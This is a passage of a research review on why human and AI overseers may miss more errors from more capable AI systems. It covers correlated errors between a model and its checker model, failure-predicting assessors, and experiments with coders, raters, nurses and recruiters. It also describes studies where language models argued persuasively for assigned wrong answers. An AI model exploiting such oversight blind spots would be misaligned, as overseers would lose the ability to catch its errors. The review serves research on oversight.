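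Someone who knows the theory can predict these errors more easily, because it identifies both the risky problems and the probable wrong answer. Everyone else will probably find them harder to notice. An overseer who finds the same wrong conclusion natural has no reason to question it, even after reading the problem carefully, whereas a stranger mistake, such as concluding that the contract covers a swimming pool, would stand out. This is an inference from what makes these fallacies common in people, as the experiment did not include human checkers.

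In the same work, reversing the order of the statements made many models commit significantly fewer fallacies, as it does with people. An overseer could therefore ask a question with the statements in each order and look more closely if the answer changes. This test would miss any error that appears in both orders.

### When one model checks another

Companies that can't afford enough human checkers can have a second AI model review the first one's work. This helps most if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the strong translator makes 10 errors in 1,000 documents, and a second model with the same error rate checks its work by translating the same documents. The second model catches an error whenever its own translation is right. If the models fail independently, the second misses 1% of the first one's errors, and one error gets through in every 10,000 documents. If the second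 model also fails on half of the documents the first gets wrong, 50 errors get through. The second model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so its benchmark score would not reveal the difference.

Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become larger and more capable. The papers they cite include *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025). If this trend continues, a company that replaces both its translator and its checker with better versions could find that the new checker catches a smaller share of the new translator's errors.

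Models from different developers also share weaknesses. *CogGym* (2026) tested how well models reproduce human judgements in published psychology experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well or badly on the same experiments, and both models' answers were more confident and less varied than people's. This shows that using a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee independence. However, the benchmark measures resemblance to people, not correctness, so it doesn't show how often one model would miss the other's errors.

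The two models still diverged sharply on some experiments, and their errors can be partly independent. Even the checker that misses half the errors would halve the number that reach the client. The danger is that a company will estimate the benefit by multiplying the two error rates, as if the errors were fully independent, and then move its human checkers to other work.

### Programs that predict where a model will fail

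A program may be able to learn a pattern that is too complicated for people to learn. Researchers use the term "assessor" for a program that estimates a model's chance of success on a particular question. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argue in *PredictaBoard* that predictability can matter more than average performance. They compare a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day but predictably fails at night with one that is better overall but fails at random. They consider the first safer because a person can take over after dark. That holds only if the person does take over and the second system still fails often enough to matter.

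PredictaBoard scores a model and an assessor together. The assessor estimates the probability that the model will answer each question correctly, and the user rejects every question whose probability is below some threshold. Raising the threshold usually leaves fewer questions but a higher proportion of correct answers. The score is the largest share of questions the user can keep while holding the error rate among them below a chosen limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region.

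The two translators show why the limit matters. Suppose the weak translator's 200 errors all fall among 250 documents in rare languages, which the assessor can recognise, while the strong translator's 30 errors follow no pattern that the assessor can find.

| Translator | Errors per 1,000 documents | Share usable with at most 5% errors | Share usable with at most 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 | 75% | 75% |
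| Strong | 30 | 100% | 0% |

An office that can tolerate 5% errors should buy the strong translator. An office that can tolerate only 1% should buy the weak translator and send the rare languages to a human, because it can't trust the strong one to meet that limit on any group of documents. Better average performance reduces the share of documents a translator can be used for only when the user's limit is strict and the remaining errors no longer follow a pattern. If the strong translator made 9 errors instead of 30, the office could use it for everything under either limit.

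To test how well assessors work in practice, Pacchiardi and colleagues collected the right and wrong answers of 41 models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Assessors train on some of these questions and then predict the models' results on others. In a harder test, they predict the results of 38 of the models on 5,761 questions from a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, without having trained on it. Assessors may not see the model's answer, so they have to identify risky questions in advance.

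Earlier work suggests that a model's success or failure does not necessarily become harder for a program to predict as the model gets stronger. In a 2024 study by Wout Schellaert and colleagues, programs called assessors predicted whether models would succeed on more than 100 tasks. The assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did, and they stayed accurate across models of different sizes. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question, and the predictions were satisfactory on familiar kinds of question but weaker on new ones.

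Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to solve this problem by describing every question in the same terms. They point out that an average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, doesn't tell a user whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one the user knows is very easy.

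Their method rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A question about someone who looks for a marble where they left it, unaware that it has moved, might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for arithmetic. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked that its ratings agreed with people's.

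They then worked out an ability profile for each of 15 language models from its results at each level of demand. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. An assessor trained on these ratings predicted individual results better than assessors that used the text of the question directly, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

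Unlike the average score, this approach could give overseers a reason for each prediction that they can understand. A warning that a contract demands more legal knowledge than the program has would show the reader what to check. But the experiment measured how well a program predicted failures, and didn't test whether seeing the predictions helped people catch more failures.

Assessors also learn more slowly when errors are rare, because they learn from a model's past failures. But unlike the translation office, a developer can run a model on many questions with known answers, so collecting enough failures mostly just costs money. Finding failures that resemble those the model will make in real use is harder.

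General scales reduce the need for examples because the abilities a model shows on one task help predict how it will do on others. They will work less well for errors that have little to do with the abilities they measure. For example, a rubric based on human abilities would presumably rate counting a few coffee mugs as easy, and so predict that a model capable of graduate-level science would count them correctly.

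## Experiments on predicting where an AI system will fail

A trained predictor learns from thousands of graded answers, while someone with a new chatbot must decide which jobs to give it after seeing perhaps ten. That decision affects later checking, since people have little reason to look closely at work they expected the system to get right.

### Judging a model from one answer

Benchmarks give every model the same questions, whereas users pick questions to suit the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, build this choice into the measure of performance:

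performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question, t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is x's share of the questions the model is given. On a benchmark these shares are fixed, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, plus some others, cannot score lower. When people choose the questions, h depends on what they believe about the model, so the more capable model can score lower.

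In the paper's example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users work out the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it everything. With 100 problems of each kind, the results are:

| Model | Problems given to it | Right | Wrong | Accuracy in use |
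|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a third of the answers its users receive are wrong. It also solves 100 problems that the first model never attempts, so it is worse overall only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the two models are equally useful.

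Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, as long as the better one makes at least one mistake and the weaker one answers at least one question correctly. The proof imagines users who give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer. Real users don't choose questions this way, so the proof doesn't show how likely a reversal is. To estimate that, they needed to know how people generalise.

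The researchers collected 18,972 judgements online, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, then estimated again. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a program on the early responses to find pairs likely to change people's minds, and concentrated the survey on those.

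People were more likely to change their expectations of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs of questions, the program estimated the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. When a model failed an easy question about colour, for instance, people doubted its ability in chemistry, but a correct answer did little to reassure them. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so its users see fewer of the answers they learn most from.

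To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues used the program's estimate of what people would believe after seeing one answer. If b is the estimated belief that the model will succeed on the next question, the score for that question is

t × b + α × (1 − t) × (1 − b)

This rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much more the wrong ones matter. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain level of confidence, α/(1 + α). The researchers then divided each model's average by the highest it could have reached. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

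| Confidence the user needs | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 turbo | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes were penalized lightly and the worst when they were penalized very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

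The reversal is real in these figures but small, with only 0.013 between the best and worst models at the 99% level. It also concerns the share of errors that people would fail to expect, not the number of such errors. When a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, the score is close to the average doubt that people would feel about the questions the model gets wrong. By that reading, people would have given every one of these models a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed. Dividing by each model's own maximum removes most of the credit for failing less often, so a model with half as many errors would score about the same if people doubted it equally on each. GPT-4 could therefore come last at this level and still harm its users the least.

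Nobody in the study deployed a model, and the scores are based on beliefs that a program estimated from a single observed answer. The models are also old, from around 2023. Llama-2 answered an economics question correctly but then failed a short sum with negative numbers, a mistake that would be surprising in a leading model of 2026. Finding out whether the reversal has grown or disappeared would require repeating the survey with harder questions.

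A smaller comparison within the study suggests why people misjudge these systems. When respondents predicted how other people would do on chemistry and logic questions, their confidence tracked the results better than when they predicted a language model's performance. The human answers came from only 15 people, but the result agrees with a 2024 experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, cited in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), in which people judged what would be difficult for a language model by what is difficult for humans.

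### Which error boundaries people can learn

Users normally see more than one answer from a system. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which they could learn where a system fails. Players decided whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI adviser called Marvin made a recommendation, which the player could accept or replace by pressing a "compute" button. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice lost 16, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

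The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They could earn money only by learning Marvin's competence boundary, and they found out after every round whether they had chosen well. One player, whose Marvin was wrong about small circles, first learned to override it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and made one more mistake with a red one before working out that colour was irrelevant. Most of the player's wrong decisions came before about the 45th round.

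Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also earned less when the objects had more features.

The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. In some versions of the game, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the risky kind of object but was always right about everything else. The share of players making the best choice rose during the game in all these versions. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the risky objects and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to half, with hardly any improvement.

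The payments probably explain part of that last result. With a 15% failure rate on the "safe" objects, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so a player who never trusted Marvin gave up very little. Players also had no way to learn which of the safe objects would go wrong. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make learning look easier than it is.

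The experiment varied the pattern of Marvin's errors but didn't follow Marvin through a series of improvements. Its results would support the worry that competence hides a system's limits if better systems lost their regular failures before their scattered ones. The benchmark evidence on this is mixed, since GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on easy questions were concentrated in a few families. Rare errors would make it slower to learn where a system fails even when the boundary is simple, since the player who worked out the small circles needed to see several mistakes first.

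### Updates that break what people have learned

Improving a system can also make what people have learned about it wrong. In related work from 2019, which they summarise in the same paper, Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a system with a more accurate one can make the person and the system perform worse together. This happens when the new version fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The researchers measure the problem by backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right.

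High backward compatibility isn't necessarily reassuring. Suppose a weak translator makes 200 errors per 1,000 documents, all among 250 documents in rare languages. The office sends those 250 to a human, so no errors get through. An update then cuts the errors to 30 but spreads them evenly over all the documents. Accuracy rises from 80% to 97%, and backward compatibility is also 97%. But if the office keeps its old routine, 22 or 23 errors fall among the 750 documents that nobody checks.

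This can happen even if every error is easy to see, because people are looking for errors in the wrong place. Unlike the loss of a cue, it should also be temporary, provided that the office discovers the new errors before the next update. Bansal and colleagues suggest penalising new errors during training, particularly on cases where users have learned to trust the system. This would sometimes make the system slightly less accurate, and it would not help an office that checks everything anyway.

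### Consultants on the wrong side of the frontier

Professionals who know a task well don't necessarily know whether an AI system can do it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment, first reported in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good instructions for it.

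On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. The researchers also chose a business problem that they expected to be too hard for GPT-4. Consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interviews to solve it, according to an online summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Of those working without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The groups with GPT-4 were therefore about 2.6 and 1.9 times as likely to be wrong.

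Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do well a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it. They say workers find the boundary hard to see in advance because the models have abilities that nobody deliberately built, those abilities keep changing, and wrong answers look plausible. Generating ideas was easy for the models, but basic mathematics was hard for some of them, even though people expect a computer to manage it.

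The experiment is good evidence that AI can mislead experts on familiar work, but weaker evidence about how well they can predict where it will fail. The consultants didn't choose which tasks to give to GPT-4, and the main results don't separate those who wrongly expected it to succeed from those who had doubts but missed the error. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a better one would have misled them more. The researchers chose the problem because it was hard for GPT-4, so the result can't show how often consultants meet such problems. But the fact that they found one suggests that people who look for a model's limits may be much better at finding them than people who are trying to finish their work.

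### Whether repeated errors reduce trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people correct a wrong idea of a system after it makes mistakes depends on their being told about the mistakes. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers told a language model which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make false statements.

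The third experiment is the most useful here. It assigned 420 students at random to an assistant that was right about the first four questions or wrong about all of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very sure of. Some students held a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer:

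| Correct answers revealed? | Assistant's first four answers | After a conversation | After a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | All wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | All right | 38% | 19% |
| No | All wrong | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, seeing a good record made students about three times as likely to accept a false answer in conversation. Because the records were randomly assigned, this is rare direct evidence for the second claim, that overseers miss a larger share of a better system's errors. However, the experiment compared always being wrong with always being right, a much larger difference than a real improvement, which would be from usually right to nearly always right.

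Students also did not accept more wrong answers from the better assistant. It was wrong on one question in five, so students accepted an average of 0.67 wrong answers from it. The bad assistant was wrong five times. Even if students had accepted each of those answers only 21% of the time, they would have accepted an average of about one wrong answer each.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. An earlier experiment with 128 students gave the same result. On a final question they were unsure about, 90% followed an assistant that had been right every time, and 89% followed one that had been wrong every time. The students rated the bad assistant as wrong somewhat more often, so they may have suspected it without acting on the suspicion. People can use an assistant's past errors to judge it only if they find out about them, and they often ask an assistant because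 they don't know the answer.

Trust also began high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and recruited participants online, the model persuaded 83% of those it disagreed with on the first question, compared with 50% for human advisers. Reliance on helpful assistants had little room to rise after that, while reliance on bad ones fell as participants received feedback. Unlike an operator who grows complacent over months of smooth running, these users needed hardly any track record to trust the system, and they stopped trusting it only after seeing it fail.

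Knowing the subject gave participants some protection against being misled. Across the experiments, participants who were 50% confident in their answers were almost as easy to persuade towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. Among participants who were 90% confident, the models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when the models were right.

Unlike an ordinary translation program or search assistant, the models were arguing to persuade, so the acceptance rates may be higher than they would be for unintentional mistakes. The participants also saw the answer and the argument for it before deciding, so the experiments tested a mix of predicting failures and checking finished output.

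### Reputation, experience and expertise

People also judge a system by what they have heard about it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) controlled which model people used and varied what they were told about its capability. Their evaluations followed the description more closely than the model's performance. Impressive benchmark results for a new model could therefore raise expectations on every task, including those where it is no better than the previous model.

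*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly reports that users carried early beliefs about an assistant from one kind of task to another, as if forming a single opinion of it. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, people usually concluded nothing about an unrelated question from one answer. This may be because the survey asked about an unnamed model, whereas people who check grammar and plan trips with one assistant in the same window are likely to judge it as a whole. The 2026 paper recommends showing reliability separately for each kind of task.

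The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of long experience. Vafa's respondents saw one answer before each revised judgement, Bansal's players had one game, and Jones's participants had five short conversations. Someone who has used the same system every day for a year might know far better how it behaves. They can also learn from colleagues. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites interviews in which software developers said they had learned what a tool could do partly from other users. But a year of use without feedback might teach them very little, and the system will probably have changed during that time.

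Expertise can mean knowledge of the work or knowledge of the system. The consultants knew the work but still didn't foresee the system's failures. Bansal's players could learn only how the system behaved. A translator who knows contract law and has spent months testing one program on difficult clauses would have both kinds of knowledge, and might foresee failures that neither group could.

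## Experiments on catching errors in AI output

A translator who can predict where a program will fail still has to find the error in the finished contract. To study this step, researchers give people completed AI work, some of it wrong, and count the errors they correct. Most of these experiments, like the error-spotting study by Zhou and colleagues, measure how often people miss errors but not whether they would miss more from a better system. The few that also vary how good the system is bear most directly on the second claim.

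### Silent and visible defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people overseeing a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they hardly looked at an agent's work unless something had visibly gone wrong. They then recruited 44 people with at least basic knowledge of Python for an experiment, and analysed the results of 36, excluding six who had taken part in a pilot and two whose sessions were incomplete.

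Each participant completed six short tasks. In each task, they asked the agent to write a function and could then read, edit and test the code. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and they were told that these checks covered only basic functionality. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, silently defective in two and visibly defective in two.

In one task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The silently defective version passed the checks but did not subtract refunds. The visibly defective version returned an empty result, so it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

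Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). They handed in defective code on the other 43 tasks, and on 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking these programmers how sure they were would have revealed little about whether the defect remained.

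The paper doesn't report how often participants repaired visible defects. That rate would mean little, because nobody could hand in the code until the checks passed. The visible defects were also cruder mistakes, so the contrast with hidden defects reflects the kind of defect as well as its visibility. A cleaner test would use the same defect with and without a failed check.

Very few of the misses came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

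| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The biggest drop comes between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing defect, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the total came to zero. Overseers see no sign of a silent failure like this until they think of the right test. In five tasks, people ran a revealing test but misread the result.

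Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably time spent repairing the defect. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of their silent defects: 17% for the six beginners, 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

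The overall rate of 39% could have been much higher or lower with a different set of six tasks. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The experiment shows that people miss silent errors, but it used only one agent, with planted defects, so it did not test whether people miss more errors from a more capable agent.

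### Scrutiny after a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants saw all three kinds of code in each of two rounds, always in the same order. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and a single extra success would have doubled their success rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

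A brief rise in alertness also doesn't fully explain the numbers. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people more careful for a while, the rate after a correct task should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The 9% figure may therefore be partly due to chance or to which people happened to be in that group.

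If the effect is real, it gives another reason why competence could raise the miss rate, because a better system would have fewer visible failures to remind its overseers to look closely. The test-track drivers described earlier felt the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle, and this did not seem to protect them, which is some evidence that such reminders fade.

Learning how earlier work turned out may help for longer. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect more often, and their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

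### Questioning a model that is usually right

The programmers did not know how often the agent made mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right, and tested whether they could find its mistakes.

In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Each person's four questions included exactly one that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly.

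The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model's own accuracy was 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. This result is common in a review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. When the AI was better than the people working with it, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination usually did better than either alone.

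People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a miss rate of 62.5%. Those 72 correct answers overstate their skill at finding errors, because in 20 of the conversations the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both, so they caught only about a fifth of the errors by questioning it.

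Contradictions are a useful sign of error, but Recchia and colleagues warn that a model with wrong but consistent beliefs would not produce them. The benchmark evidence suggests this problem could matter most on easy questions, where larger models in one family made errors that were more consistent than those of smaller models.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the benefit needs to be tested again.

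More time did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also had GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions got 73% right, and the group without them got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

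### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

An overall score can hide a change in how many errors people catch. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions were like those an overseer might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive.

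Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those for which its confidence was high. For each question, the researchers used the most common answer among three raters.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters were right 36.7% of the time alone and 20.6% with its help. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. But overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini.

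The change barely showed in the averages because help also made raters more accurate where the model was right. Sonnet got about 35% of the questions wrong, and raters' accuracy on those fell by 16 points, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points. On the other 65%, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than one point, although raters corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes.

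For some tasks, a person is there to make those corrections. In one set of tasks, raters working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. They recognised 81.2% with help from Sonnet and 84.9% with help from Gemini, although they did better on the safe plans.

Seeing alternatives did not help raters much. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time in two of the datasets. The list was in random order and did not show which answer was Sonnet's top one, so raters probably found the same wrong answer convincing on their own.

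Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the help caused the change. The raters working alone had not seen the model's answer, and part of what they lost with its help was that independence. Their independence was useful because human raters' mistakes correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other (0.60). A second model would therefore have been a poorer source of corrections.

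The researchers chose tasks on which models were right less than 70% of the time, so the study can't show how people would treat a system that is nearly always right. It also did not compare a stronger model with a weaker one.

### When wrong advice spoils an easy case

Shi's raters found the questions hard even without help. Wrong AI advice, however, misled nurses and nursing students about patients they could easily assess on their own, according to the researchers' summary of their experiments, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The 450 students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Some had no AI help, and others saw a predicted risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

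The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separate the two groups, so beyond that point nurses were more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

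Nurses without AI could read the same patient data correctly, so the cue was available, but the wrong prediction changed how nurses interpreted the data. The experiments compared good and bad advice from a single system. They don't show whether nurses would be worse at resisting misleading advice from a more accurate tool, which would give it less often.

### Recruiters with stronger and weaker AI

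Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* compares two imperfect systems. He hired 181 professional recruiters to choose candidates for a software job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's real mathematical ability.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, with one that was right about 85% of the time, or with perfect predictions. He told them how accurate their AI was. Each recruiter read 44 applications and received feedback on the first 12. The results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters, were:

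| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly put in more effort. They spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one, and followed their AI's advice much less often. The difference in decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure that also took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

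Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Recruiters had only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always meant making the right decision. The figures in the table imply that they overrode about half of the stronger AI's wrong recommendations and about 95% of the weaker one's. This fits the second claim, but 95% is hard to believe for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

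By the same calculation, recruiters also rejected 22% of the stronger AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the weaker one's, which is how the two groups could end up with almost the same accuracy. The weaker AI mainly helped the more experienced recruiters, who did worse than inexperienced ones when given perfect predictions.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, compared with 74% for the recruiters using it. He thinks it is more sensible to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one than to give them a worse AI to keep them alert. This is a good answer if accuracy is the only goal and the AI's accuracy is known. It helps less if a firm keeps recruiters to catch unusual failures that have not yet shown up in its tests.

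Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua told recruiters the stronger system had performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one "well" with "some". Recruiters may have reacted to the praise more than to the numbers. This makes it harder to say what caused the effect, although buyers of a better product usually hear more praise for it. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

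### Why a better adviser could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a model of how this could happen, in the same spirit as Lijo's model of checking. The AI gives each candidate a score, from which the recruiter works out the probability P that the candidate is good. The recruiter can then accept the likelier answer or pay an effort cost C to find out for certain. If a correct decision is worth 1, making the effort pays when

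C < P < 1 − C

A more precise AI pushes P closer to 0 or 1, so the recruiter makes the effort less often. If half the candidates are good and C is 0.1, Dell'Acqua's formulas give these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates checked | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 4% | 10 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 12.5% | 16 |
| 97% | 10% | 21% | 7 |

The miss rate rises throughout, while escaped errors rise and then fall. A moderate improvement in the AI therefore makes the final decisions worse, but a large one makes them better. The recruiter still gains from the moderate improvement, because the effort saved by checking fewer candidates outweighs the six extra mistakes. If C weighs effort against mistakes correctly, the combined burden of the two falls from the equivalent of 90 wrong decisions per 1,000 candidates to 56.

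For simplicity, Dell'Acqua assumed in the model that effort always reveals the truth. In the experiment, however, unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When checking is that unreliable, less human accuracy is lost if a better AI leads people to make less effort.

### Stronger models that argue for wrong answers

In the recruiter experiment, the stronger AI made fewer mistakes, which gave people a good reason to check less. To test whether a stronger system's errors are also harder to recognise, researchers need to hold the number of errors constant. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues that comes close to doing so. A language model argued for one answer to a question, and a judge decided whether to believe it. In this type of test, the researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, however capable it is.

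Judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so made more mistakes. The extra agreement could not have come from the models being right more often, so it probably came from better arguments. This supports the first two claims together, since wrong answers became more convincing and judges accepted more of them.

However, these models were arguing for an answer they had not chosen. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, its arguments may be weaker, or it may show signs of doubt that it would leave out if told to persuade. A stronger model in normal use would also be wrong less than half the time, so the study does not show that its users would accept more wrong answers in total.

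### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

An AI system can also get worse while people are using it, because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers call all 48 physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

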